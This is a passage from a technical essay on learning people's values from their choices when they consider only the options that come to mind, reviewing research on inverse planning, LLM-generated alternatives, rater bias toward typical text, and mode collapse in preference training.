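1. Propose a reward function and a set of generator weights.
2. For each recorded choice, put the chosen option in a set, draw $K - 1$ more options from the generator, and calculate $h(S)/m$.
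3. Repeat this many times, take the average and multiply it by $K q(a)$ to estimate the probability of that choice.
4. Multiply the estimates for all the choices together, then multiply by the prior probabilities and by the probability of the separate evidence.
5. Compare the result with that of the previous proposal, accept or reject the new one by a standard sampling rule, and start again.

The accepted proposals are a sample of reward functions and generators that jointly fit the evidence. We can check the shortcut with options A and B, where $q$ is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and B is better by 1 unit. If A is chosen from two draws, the other draw is A 90% of the time, when $h$ is 1 and $m$ is 2, and B 10% of the time, when $h$ is about 0.27 and $m$ is 1. The formula gives $2 \times 0.9 \times (0.45 + 0.027)$, or 86%, which is correct.

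The shortcut relies on options being drawn independently. If people stop searching once they have thought of something good enough, the set of options they consider depends on the reward function and on the order in which options come to mind. The learner would then have to simulate the search from the beginning, which would take much more computing time.

### Similar models under other names

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) contains a similar model of people with limited mental capacity, for whom departing from a starting tendency, such as a clinical guideline, takes mental effort. The best policy multiplies that tendency by an exponential of each action's long-run value, much as in Matějka and McKay's formula. This has the same form as choice after many draws when repeats count, with the starting tendency in place of $q$. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement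 learning, a standard method that uses Boltzmann-rational choice, is the case in which the tendency is the same for every action. In terms of draws, this amounts to assuming that every option comes to mind equally easily.

Jarrett and colleagues let the researcher decide which parameters to fix and which to infer. They suggest, for example, fixing the values a doctor ought to have and inferring how flexible the doctor's decisions look. To learn somebody's values, a system would do the opposite, fixing the generator and inferring the values. They describe their results as "as-if" interpretations, not claims about what goes on in a doctor's head. Such interpretations are enough for describing behaviour but not for a system that will cook somebody's dinner, because two of them can fit the behaviour equally well and lead to different meals.

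Other researchers have modelled different limitations. Rawat and Rust describe a method in which a person decides how closely to observe the world by weighing better decisions against the cost of information, and the learner infers both the reward and that cost from the person's choices. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) models a person as choosing Boltzmann-rationally from a set of single actions and ready-made routines. People may take a familiar routine that works well enough because finding the best plan is too hard. This set resembles a consideration set, but its routines are those available to the person rather than those that happened to come to mind.

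### Inferring what a driver ignores

The closest working system infers which objects a person overlooks. Banerjee and colleagues, who published it in October 2025, call it attention-aware inverse planning. A simulated driver forms a *construal*, a simplified picture of the road that includes some objects and leaves out the rest, and then drives as if the picture were complete. The driver forms construal $C$ in situation $s$ with probability

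$$\pi_\lambda(C \mid s) \propto \exp\Bigl[V(s, \pi_C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \phi_i(s, C)\Bigr]$$

$V(s, \pi_C)$ is the reward the driver would really earn by planning with that picture. $|C|$ is the number of objects in it, each of which costs one point of mental effort. $\phi_i$ counts the objects of kind $i$, such as ice patches, and $\lambda_i$ is the driver's bias towards noticing that kind. The probability of a recorded drive $\zeta$ is then a sum over construals:

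$$P(\zeta \mid \lambda) = \sum_C \pi_\lambda(C \mid s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This has the same structure as the sum over consideration sets. The construal replaces the set, $\pi_\lambda$ replaces the generator, and $\pi_C$, which gives the driver's actions under that construal, replaces the selection rule. Suppose noticing an ice patch would earn a driver 8 more points, minus 1 point for the effort of noticing it. An unbiased driver then has a 99.9% chance of noticing the patch. With a bias of −10, the chance falls to about 5%.

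To test the method, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 for ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 trips across 25 scenes. The method recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but those for parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car loses a driver 100 points, so the benefit of noticing one in the way outweighs most biases. Drivers with biases of −20 and −50 will both notice the car and steer round it, so the learner can't tell them apart by their behaviour.

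This result depends on the assumption that people notice whatever matters most at the moment. In the dinner and months experiments, whether people thought of an option depended little on how good it was in the present situation. A version for options would therefore need to replace $V(s, \pi_C)$ with something like a cached value. Its simulated people would overlook important things more often, so the learner would observe more of the consequences.

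Standard inverse reinforcement learning could not reproduce the driver who crossed both ice patches. Its best imitation largely avoided the second patch, steered more erratically than the driver, and sometimes never reached the destination. This is probably because a driver who enjoys ice still plans for the skid, unlike one who hasn't noticed the ice.

The researchers then tested the method on more realistic roads, using ten busy scenes from public traffic recordings by Waymo, the driverless-car company. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The simulated driver was a trained program that could see only one other vehicle at a time, so a scene with 15 vehicles had 15 possible construals. Three biases, including one for vehicles on a possible collision course, influenced which vehicle the driver saw. The method reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 short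 trips each, about 12 minutes of driving in total per driver.

The method inferred the biases of simulated drivers in real traffic. It was also given the reward function and the kinds of bias to look for. Banerjee and colleagues leave joint inference of rewards and biases to future work, along with tests on human drivers. Their simulated driver also overlooks objects rather than actions. A driver who overlooks ice thinks a dangerous route is safe, while a driver who doesn't think of a route never compares it with the others.

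People may also not form construals in this way. A person would seemingly have to plan with the full picture first to know how useful a simplified one will be, which defeats the purpose of simplifying. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people instead imagine a few steps, look for obstacles just ahead, add those to the picture and carry on. They compared the two theories on earlier experiments in which people planned a route through a maze. In two of these, obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, which showed what each person had looked at. The just-in-time model's predictions had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with what people looked at, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the model behind attention-aware inverse planning. The two models did about equally well in an experiment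 that tested memory for the obstacles.

If the just-in-time model is right, what a person notices depends on the first plan they happened to try. A driver who starts planning a route along the left of the road may never look at the obstacles on the right. The learner would then have to infer that first plan too, whereas Banerjee and colleagues' driver settles on one construal at the start. (The mazes stayed on screen while people planned, so this evidence may not extend to options that people have to retrieve from memory.)

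### Recovering a reward along with a blind spot

An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), does combine an unknown reward with an unknown construal. In its example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise that the building is open, she goes to the fast-food restaurant, and an observer who assumes that she knew will conclude that she prefers it.

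The researchers simulated this with three mazes in which some walkers didn't understand that they could pass through light-coloured squares. One such walker preferred the pink goal but reached it in only one of the three mazes, because every route to it in the other two crossed those squares. A learner that inferred only the reward became confident that the walker preferred the yellow goal, whereas one that inferred the reward and the construal together correctly inferred the preference for pink.

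The joint learner could succeed because one maze had an open path to the pink goal. The walker's choice there revealed the preference, and the detours in the other mazes revealed the misunderstanding. If the pink goal had been out of reach in all three mazes, the joint learner would have had much less evidence. The method therefore benefits from variation in the available options, just as it helps to see what somebody orders when the pasta runs out.

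Rane and colleagues also showed the walks to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred and whether the walker understood the squares. Their answers about the preferred goal were much closer to the joint learner's than to the reward-only learner's. The comparison covers only a few mazes, and the question about the squares would have reminded people to consider a misunderstanding. The result still suggests that ordinary observers allow for what someone else may not have realised.

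These participants were judging simulated walkers, so the study doesn't show that a learner can recover real people's values. No machine-learning study appears to have inferred an unknown reward function from real people's choices while also fitting a model of which options came to mind. Economists such as Goeree have estimated tastes and awareness together from real purchases, but the products came from a known catalogue, and advertising changed which ones buyers knew about. Zhang and colleagues modelled how real people recall options but measured values separately with menus.

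### Using a language model to list the alternatives

The generator needs a list of options to which it can assign probabilities. Nobody has such a list for most everyday problems, but a language model can produce one. Chen, Thomas and colleagues, who studied the couple sharing a burrito, did this with a version of Meta's Llama model. It read a short story and usually proposed two to four other things the pair could have done. In separate queries, it rated every action from 0 to 6 for how well it met the pair's goal, how much effort it took and how much it exposed them to each other, as biting the same burrito does. The researchers then calculated the utility of each action as

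$$U(a) = w_v\, d\, g(a) - w_e\, \text{effort}(a) - w_d\, \text{risk}(a)\,(1 - I)^{\gamma}$$

where $d$ is how much the pair want the food, $g(a)$ is how fully the action provides it, and $I$ is how intimate they are. The three $w$ terms are weights, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly intimacy removes the discomfort. An onlooker who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice among the listed actions can work backwards from the sharing to the pair's relationship or their appetite.

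Across six experiments with 1,554 people, the model's predictions correlated with participants' average judgements at about 0.99, almost as high as the correlation between one half of the participants and the other. The researchers tested the model on stories they had not used to fit it, and weights fitted to stories about food also worked for stories about lending a phone or sharing a blanket.

However, this close match provides little evidence that the language model lists the right options. All the versions the researchers compared used the same lists, so the experiments tested the formula for utility. Chen and colleagues did not compare the lists with alternatives that people came up with themselves. After seeing the results, they changed the model to give more weight to alternatives relevant to the question when the pair's action was surprising. The fitted strength of this adjustment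 was 8.85 in one experiment and 0.42 in another, which suggests that it isn't a stable feature of how people reason.

Reward inference also needs lists that are generated differently. The language model was given what the pair did, and the question participants had to answer, before it proposed alternatives, which is reasonable for modelling an onlooker. But the pair had to think of their options before they acted, so a generator for reward inference should be given only the situation. It should also reflect who is choosing, whereas here the model was prompted to answer as an ordinary adult from the United States.

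Chen and colleagues had the language model produce 20 lists for each version of a story, worked out a prediction from each list and allowed for all of them when fitting people's answers. A reward learner should combine lists differently, by averaging the probability of the observed choice over the possible lists before applying Bayes' rule. Suppose the peanut shopper is equally likely to have noticed both packs or only the flashy one. With both packs in the set, the learner would be 88% confident that the shopper cares about packaging, and with only the flashy one it would stay at 50%. Averaging these two conclusions gives 69%, but the correct answer is 63%, because buying the flashy pack is itself evidence that the shopper noticed nothing else.

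People also do things that nobody listed in advance. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had a language model propose both the possible preferences and the possible actions of a character choosing what to eat. When the character did something that wasn't among the proposed actions, they divided the evidence among those actions according to how similar each was in meaning to what the character did. But a language model also played the character. Two language models may well propose the same meals, so this was an easy test of whether a machine can anticipate which options occur to somebody else.

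### Calibrating the generator

Choices alone seldom separate people's values from the options that come to mind, so the learner needs other data to estimate which options people think of. People could list the options they can think of in a situation, or make a choice and then report which options they had considered. Researchers could also give similar people the same decision, some with a menu of options and some without.

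If people draw many candidates and repeats count, the learner can work out how much more often one option comes to mind than another by dividing the odds of choosing it without a menu by the odds with one. In the A and B example, people without a menu choose A over B at odds of about 3.3 to 1. With both options in front of them, the odds are about 0.37 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 9, which is exactly how many times more often A comes to mind than B. The learner could do this for a few dozen familiar options, fit the weights $w_1$ to $w_5$ to the results, and use those weights to predict $q$ for options that never appeared on a menu. If people ignore repeats, the division no longer gives the right ratio, and the learner has to fit the full model to both sets of choices.

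Reports of what people considered need to be converted into $q$, the probability that an option comes to mind on a single draw. If people make $K$ draws, the share who consider an option at least once is $1 - (1 - q)^K$. With four draws, practically everyone considers option A, which has a $q$ of 0.9, and 34% of people consider option B, which has a $q$ of 0.1. A learner that used these shares as $q$ would infer that A is about three times as likely as B to come to mind on each draw, when it is actually nine times as likely.

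Errors in $q$ carry straight over into the inferred values. With many draws and repeats counted, the learner estimates the difference in value between A and B as

$$\hat u(A) - \hat u(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} - \log \frac{\hat q(A)}{\hat q(B)}\right]$$

where $P$ is how often the person chooses each option and $\hat q$ is the learner's estimate of $q$. The choices contribute 1.2 at $\beta = 1$. If the learner has measured $q$ correctly as 0.9 and 0.1, it subtracts 2.2 and finds that B is better by 1, which is the truth. If it has estimated 0.7 and 0.3, it subtracts only 0.85 and still concludes that A is better, by 0.35. It has removed over a third of the original error and is still wrong about which option the person prefers.

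In this example, the learner gets the order right only if its estimate of $q$ for A is above 77%, the rate at which people choose A. If 20 people are asked for the first thing that comes to mind, there is about a 4% chance that the estimate will be too low. Estimating $q$ is much harder for rare options. If an option is the first thought of one person in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 people will mention it. The learner would then have to guess $q$ from the option's features, and a guess that is ten times too high lowers the option's inferred value by 2.3 units.

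The learner should therefore carry its uncertainty about $q$ through to its conclusions rather than settle on a single estimate. If 0.7 and 0.9 are both plausible for A, both orderings of A and B are plausible too, so the learner has a good reason to ask.

The weights may also not transfer from one task to another, as the conflicting results on frequency suggest. Even within one task, a group's average $q$ can be badly wrong for an individual member. If nine people in ten always think of A and the tenth always thinks of B instead, the average $q$ for A is 0.9, but each person's own value is either 1 or 0.

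Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that the need for outside data extends to the comparisons used to train language models, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. In Xing's model, the log-odds of picking one answer are $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in value, $\beta$ is how much attention the person gives it, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. Any proposed values can fit the data perfectly with some set of defaults. The $\log q$ term in reward inference has the same form as $\eta$, so the same result applies to it.

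Xing suggests recording how long people take to choose. In an existing experiment, 25 people made more than 31,000 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single answer carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times carried some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Speed would be harder to interpret for open-ended choices, because somebody who answers at once may have found one option far better than the rest or may have thought of only one.

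### Changing what the learner asks

Another approach is to change the situation so that the learner has less to guess, most simply by showing people the option they may have missed. Option C from the earlier example is better than A by 5 units but comes up in only one draw in a thousand. With many draws and repeats counted, choices from memory fit this truth exactly as well as they fit the theory that C comes to mind as easily as A and is worse by 1.8, so no number of them can distinguish the two. When both options are on a menu, the person should choose C 99% of the time if C is better by 5, but only 14% of the time if it is worse by 1.8. A single choice of C from the menu therefore makes the truth seven times more plausible relative to the alternative.

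The joint model would help to decide which options to show the person. Showing options that they have probably considered, or that they would dislike under every plausible reward function, wastes their time. It is more useful to show options that might be very good and that are unlikely, under the generator, to have come to mind.

Showing people the options does not guarantee that they compare them carefully. Xing gives an example with three items worth 2, 1 and 0. People prefer the better item in every pair, but only the difference between the second and third items is easy to see. The second item therefore beats the third by a wide margin, while the first narrowly beats each of the others. The standard method fits one score per item to all the margins, and it ranks the second item above the first.

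The learner could also ask people what they considered. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability that the shopper considered the dull pack of peanuts. Suppose people mention 70% of the options they considered and wrongly mention 5% of those they didn't. If the shopper mentions the dull pack, the probability that they considered it rises to 78%. If they don't, it falls to 7%. The learner can include either answer in the joint model as part of $E$.

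Merker, Walker and Bobu tested a more targeted question with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), published in May, a person guides the arm by hand to show it how to move. The person may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass at varying distances from a laptop. The robot cannot tell whether they don't care about the laptop or were just busy with the cup. In the researchers' model, the probability of a movement $\tau$ is

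$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Bigr)$$

where $\phi_i$ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person values it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they gave it. If $\beta_i$ is near 0, the demonstrations carry no information about $\theta_i$.

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and compares that variation with simulations of a person who did or didn't attend to them. A language model removes features that few people would care about, such as the position of a fork. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from them, it gives each feature more weight in the demonstrations where the person was probably attending to it. In simulations, this method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about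 features at random.

Twelve people then tried it with a real robot arm. Each gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after the robot named the neglected feature. On a scale where the best and worst available movements are 1 point apart, the robot's performance improved by 0.021 when it named the feature. Performance got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot move.

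The improvement was small and depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the robot gave all features equal weight throughout, performance fell by 0.017 even in the condition where it had named the feature. When it used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Naming the feature may therefore have helped mainly by giving the robot information about what people were attending to, and less by improving the demonstrations.

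The study with people also left out the hardest parts of the problem. The researchers chose the neglected feature in advance, and the robot always named it correctly. They told participants about all four goals at the start and reminded them before each condition, so nobody had failed to think of the laptop. An equivalent test for option generation would have the robot mention a way of doing the task that the person had never considered.

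Such questions can change the behaviour the learner wants to measure. After the robot named one feature, people's demonstrations varied more on the features it hadn't named, probably because people were attending less to those features. A learner that assumed this variation reflected people's values would conclude that they cared less about spilling coffee after hearing the laptop mentioned. Conlon found a similar shift in attention after telling people things they already knew.

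A question may also create a preference the person didn't have. If a robot asks how far to stay from the laptop, the person may reasonably infer that distance matters. Merker and colleagues could not have detected this, because they told participants what to care about. They suggest having the robot ask whether a feature matters before it requests demonstrations, but that question also draws attention to the feature.

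Waiting to see whether a new preference lasts wouldn't show whether it was genuine. A shopper who buys the dull peanuts after a reminder and goes back to the flashy ones a month later may have been humouring the robot, or may have forgotten the dull pack again. A fairer test would put both packs in front of the shopper at that point, without recommending either. The learner could also include among its suggestions some options that it expects people to reject. If people choose those too, they are probably responding to the suggestion and not to the option.

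## Language models trained on human behaviour

Companies train language models on text that people wrote and on people's preferences between answers. Option generation affects these two kinds of data differently, because a writer can put down only what came to mind, whereas a rater judges answers that already exist.

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The result is a *base model*. Developers then usually turn it into an assistant in two steps. They train it on demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts, and then on comparisons in which a rater picks the better of two answers. (Many add practice on problems that a computer can mark, where no rater is involved.)

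### One prompt, two kinds of data

Suppose a user says their car has broken down on the way to the airport and asks what to do, and a developer has 100 people each write an example answer. If 98 of them suggest finding another ride and two suggest ringing the airline to ask for a later flight, a model that imitates these answers will suggest ringing the airline about 2% of the time.

That correctly predicts what people write. But a learner that assumed every writer had weighed both suggestions would conclude, at $\beta = 1$, that they thought the phone call worse by 3.9 units, the logarithm of 98/2, when most of them may never have thought of the phone call. Internet text has the same problem, though it is probably less severe where authors took their time, because someone who spends a month on a travel guide will think of more options than someone typing a quick reply.

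In the comparison step, the rater can prefer the phone call without having thought of it, as long as one of the model's two answers mentions it. If the model suggests the call 2% of the time, about 39 of every 1,000 pairs will offer a choice between the call and another ride. If raters pick the call in 73% of those pairs, the learner correctly infers that it is better by 1 unit, because it treats the rater as choosing between only the two answers shown. Rarity makes an option look bad in demonstrations, but in comparisons it only reduces the amount of evidence about the option, unless the model never suggests it at all.

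The rater's own thoughts still matter a little. If both answers leave out the airline and the rater doesn't think of it, the rater has no reason to mark them down. Their thoughts matter more when raters score answers one at a time, because they have to work out for themselves what a better answer would contain.

Rarity returns when the developer uses the learned reward to adjust the model. The standard method rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the probability of an answer $y$ ends up as

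$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\kappa}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of that answer before this step, $r(y)$ is its learned reward, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the formula for a person who draws many candidates and then chooses, with $\pi_0$ in place of $q$ and $1/\kappa$ in place of $\beta$. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, the model goes from suggesting the phone call 2% of the time to 13%, although most raters prefer it. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, the figure is over 99%. In practice, training mostly strengthens answers that the model happens to produce, so a very rare suggestion may never get the chance to benefit.

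### Samples that drift towards the ideal

If people's first thoughts mix what is common with what is ideal, a model trained on their writing might do the same. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adapting the flubbing experiment. The researchers gave GPT-4 a list of 100 amounts of time that people spend on an invented hobby, "glubbing", with a grade for each amount, and asked for the first number that came to mind. The numbers tended to be above the average when more glubbing was better and below it when less was better. When asked for the average instead, GPT-4 gave answers with no detectable shift. Adults in the experiments on invented tools showed a similar pattern.

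The prompt also described doctors advising people to glub as much as possible, so GPT-4 may have answered as if it had been asked for a sensible amount. The same doubt applies to the experiment with people.

Sivaprasad and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on 500 real quantities, such as daily hours of television. They asked it separately for the average, the ideal and simply "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day". In 304 of the 444 usable cases (68%), the answer to the last question was on the ideal side of the average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They repeated this with other models, including five versions of Meta's Llama before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

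| Model | Answers on the ideal side, base model | Answers on the ideal side, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73% | 78% |

The base models average 62% and the assistants 69%, so about two-thirds of the excess over 50% is present before any training on example answers or ratings, and the excess is greater in larger models.

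These percentages measure how often an answer falls on the ideal side of the average, not how far it moves. They may also partly reflect skew in the quantities themselves. A few people watch television all day, which pulls the average above what a typical person watches. A model that gave the typical figure would therefore land below the average, on the ideal side, even if the ideal had no influence on it. The same problem affects a test in which GPT-4 played a doctor estimating how many weeks a patient would need to recover. Its estimate was on the ideal side of the average in 26 of 35 cases, but the ideal was usually shorter than the average, and recovery times often have a long tail too. The glubbing experiment is better evidence that the ideal influences the answers, because the researchers used a symmetric set of amounts and reversed which end was ideal.

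The comparison with people is the weakest part of the work. *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, compared GPT-4 with people on 40 everyday quantities from the human study. It found essentially no correlation (−0.02) between how far people's first numbers moved towards the ideal and how far GPT-4's did. However, GPT-4 answered most of the questions with a number near 3, including 3.7 calories in a day and 3.2 hours of sleep in a night. Since it usually gave an ideal of zero and an average well above 3, these answers often counted as drift towards the ideal. They look more like a default reply to "the first number that comes to mind", so the correlation is very weak evidence about whether models and people have different ideals. The 2025 version of the test dropped that phrase.

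The experiments measure a bias in what a model generates. This bias affects the content of answers as well as their style, and a doctor who relied on such an estimate could send a patient home too early. But the experiments don't use a reward function, so their results are evidence about which options a model puts forward and only indirectly about the values it has learned.

They also don't establish that people's biased first thoughts caused the drift. The drift in base models fits that explanation, but it fits a simpler one equally well. People write about how much television is healthy as well as how much they watch, and a model trained on both kinds of text could mix the two even if no writer's first thoughts were biased. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) lists the source of the ideals as an open question. To settle it, researchers could train small models on two sets of invented reports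 with the same frequencies, add advice to one set, and check whether only that set produces the drift.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Raters can favour typical text even when they see every option. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) using HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had scored for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a base model gave to its wording. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. An answer's chance of getting the higher score was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

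They describe the learned reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for typical text. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. The second term closely resembles the $\log q$ bias in reward inference, but it has a different cause. These raters had the less typical answer in front of them and still gave it a lower score.

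Putting this reward into the formula for the trained model gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\kappa}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\kappa}$$

The exponent is above 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive, so common answers become even more common. Suppose two pieces of advice for the stranded traveller are equally good, and the base model gives the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. If $\alpha$ equals $\kappa$, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 94% to 6%. Researchers call this loss of variety *mode collapse*.

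The preference for typical text was measured, but its role in mode collapse is inferred from this derivation. The estimate of $\alpha$, 0.57, uses the average log-probability per word or word fragment, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. We therefore can't put 0.57 into the exponent to calculate how much variety a model should lose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other causes are also plausible, including the training method itself.

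It is also debatable whether the raters were biased. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing tends to be more predictable. If raters scored typical answers higher because they were easier to follow, they were judging helpfulness reasonably. The researchers also report that in four other tests on preference data, base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52 to 62% of pairs. One of those datasets used GPT-4's judgements instead of people's, so not all of this evidence concerns human raters.

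The paper describes a likely bias in evaluation that training could turn into a bias in generation. The bias mostly concerns style, because the measure depends heavily on wording. An answer that suggests phoning the airline might score badly because the idea is unusual, or only if it is oddly phrased. Researchers could separate these explanations by having raters compare usual and unusual suggestions written in equally plain language. Only a dislike of the unusual suggestion itself would distort what the model learns about people's values.

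*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers did not inherently narrow a model's output, which could be too uniform or too varied depending on the model and the data. It also describes earlier research in which training on preferences did reduce variety, and notes that collecting more preference data doesn't solve the problem.

### Asking for five answers instead of one

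Models can often still produce the options they leave out. *Verbalized Sampling* tests a remedy of the same name, in which the user asks for several answers and the probability of each. When asked five separate times for a joke about coffee, a model gave the same joke each time, but it gave five different jokes when asked for five with their probabilities. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety.

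Most of the benefit for jokes seems to come from requesting a list. People rated how different two jokes were on a four-point scale, and the average was 1.83 for jokes requested one at a time, 2.93 for jokes from a plain list and 3.01 for jokes from a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little advantage in asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 93% of the possible answers when it was asked to list them all, and 87% when it was also asked to add probabilities.

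A developer who wants raters to see unusual advice could therefore have the model list suggestions before choosing which two to compare. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build training data, describes a later intervention called DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers when selecting examples. Both approaches would produce more comparisons from which to estimate a rater's preference for the familiar, though neither would remove it.

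### Predicting what people do or what they approve of

A learner might use a language model to predict how people choose. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared the predictions of 120 base models with those of the assistants that the same companies had built from them, which the paper calls *aligned* models. Each model read the record of a game up to the point where a human player had to decide, for example, whether to accept an offer. The researchers then compared the probability that the model gave to each possible decision with what the player did. The data covered 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of repeated game.

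The table shows how many times each kind of model predicted people better, after the researchers had removed pairs whose predictions were unusable.

| Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
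| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the typical base model's correlation with human decisions exceeded its counterpart's by 0.43 in negotiation but by only 0.11 in the matrix games. The prompt format doesn't explain the result, because base models still won about five times as often as their counterparts when both received identical prompts.

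Aligned models did better when players had no history to react to. In bargaining, they won by 61 to 32 in the first round but lost by 82 to 4 in later rounds. Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment shifts predictions towards behaviour that people approve of. A player who has received three insulting offers may reject a fair one out of spite, and few raters would endorse that. In one-off games, people behave more as textbooks recommend, and the aligned models' predictions were also closer to the textbook solution. This pattern suggests that alignment did not simply damage the models, since that should have made them worse everywhere.

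The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the raters' influence, because most aligned models had learned from example answers as well as preferences, and either kind of training could have changed their predictions. The opponents in the repeated games were also language models, although the players didn't know this for certain.

Players in these games were given every option, so the study doesn't measure which options people think of. It shows a bias in how aligned models predict people's evaluations and choices. The bias affects which actions the models predict, not only their style, but a model can be wrong about what people do without being wrong about what they value. The bias could still mislead reward inference indirectly. A learner that used an aligned model to represent people would assign a low probability to the spiteful rejection, and might explain it by inferring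 that the player disliked money. A base model is probably safer for modelling repeated interactions, but nobody has established whether it is also better at predicting which options people think of.

### Whether models suggest what people miss

An assistant could point out options its user had overlooked, but it would have little to add if it thought of the same few options as the user. The 2026 research on this mostly tests how models choose among options they are given.

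*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) comes closest to studying this problem. In one experiment, people and models chose between the two original options of a moral dilemma, a compromise, and an alternative that reframed the problem. Some people chose one of the two added options, so a choice between the original two would have misrepresented what they wanted. In dilemmas about giving advice, GPT-5 chose an added option 80% of the time when people did, and 50% of the time when people chose an original one. In dilemmas about acting, the figures were 66% and 65%, so GPT-5 chose the added options almost equally often whether or not people wanted them. An assistant that behaved this way could suggest a useful compromise to someone who had missed it, but could also press the same compromise on someone who had good reason to refuse.

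There is some evidence that different options stand out to models than to people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studied games in which players try to pick the same option without communicating. Models often picked the first option on the list, which people rarely do, reasoning that another model would do the same. Given a list of prizes that included money and chocolate, they tended to converge on "win nothing" because it was the odd one out. Such differences could help a model find options that people miss, but they make it a poor guide to which options people think of. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) points out that we don't know whether models use anything like human recall when they make decisions.

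How a learner questions the model also matters. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the mismatch between describing and sampling to the training that makes models follow instructions. A learner estimating $q$ for the stranded traveller could ask an assistant a thousand times what the traveller would think of and get the same answer every time. Asking once what share of people would think of each option might work better, but the learner would still have to check those shares against lists that people wrote.

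A direct test could use predicaments for which psychologists have already collected people's lists of options. Researchers would ask a current model for its own list, remove the options people had already mentioned, and offer some of the rest to new participants alongside the usual ones. If participants often chose the added options, the model would have found options that people want but overlook, but if they rejected them, the people who wrote the original lists may have had good reason to leave them out. The models in the studies above, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, are older than those now in use, so such a test could easily give different results.

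Meanwhile, the options people think of may change. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, warn that repeated exposure to similar answers from language models could make human thought more uniform. This long-run effect is a conjecture, but there is short-run evidence about writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI could improve individual stories while making them more alike. When people write with such help, the text that later models learn from includes options a model suggested as well as those the writer thought of. If developers recorded the assistant's suggestions, they could at least tell which options a writer had been shown.

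## When not considering an option expresses a value

The case for correcting a learner that ignores option generation rests on an argument in three steps:

1. A person's values are what they would choose if they compared every available option.
2. People compare only the few options that come to mind.
3. Their choices therefore misstate their values, and a learner should correct for the missing options.

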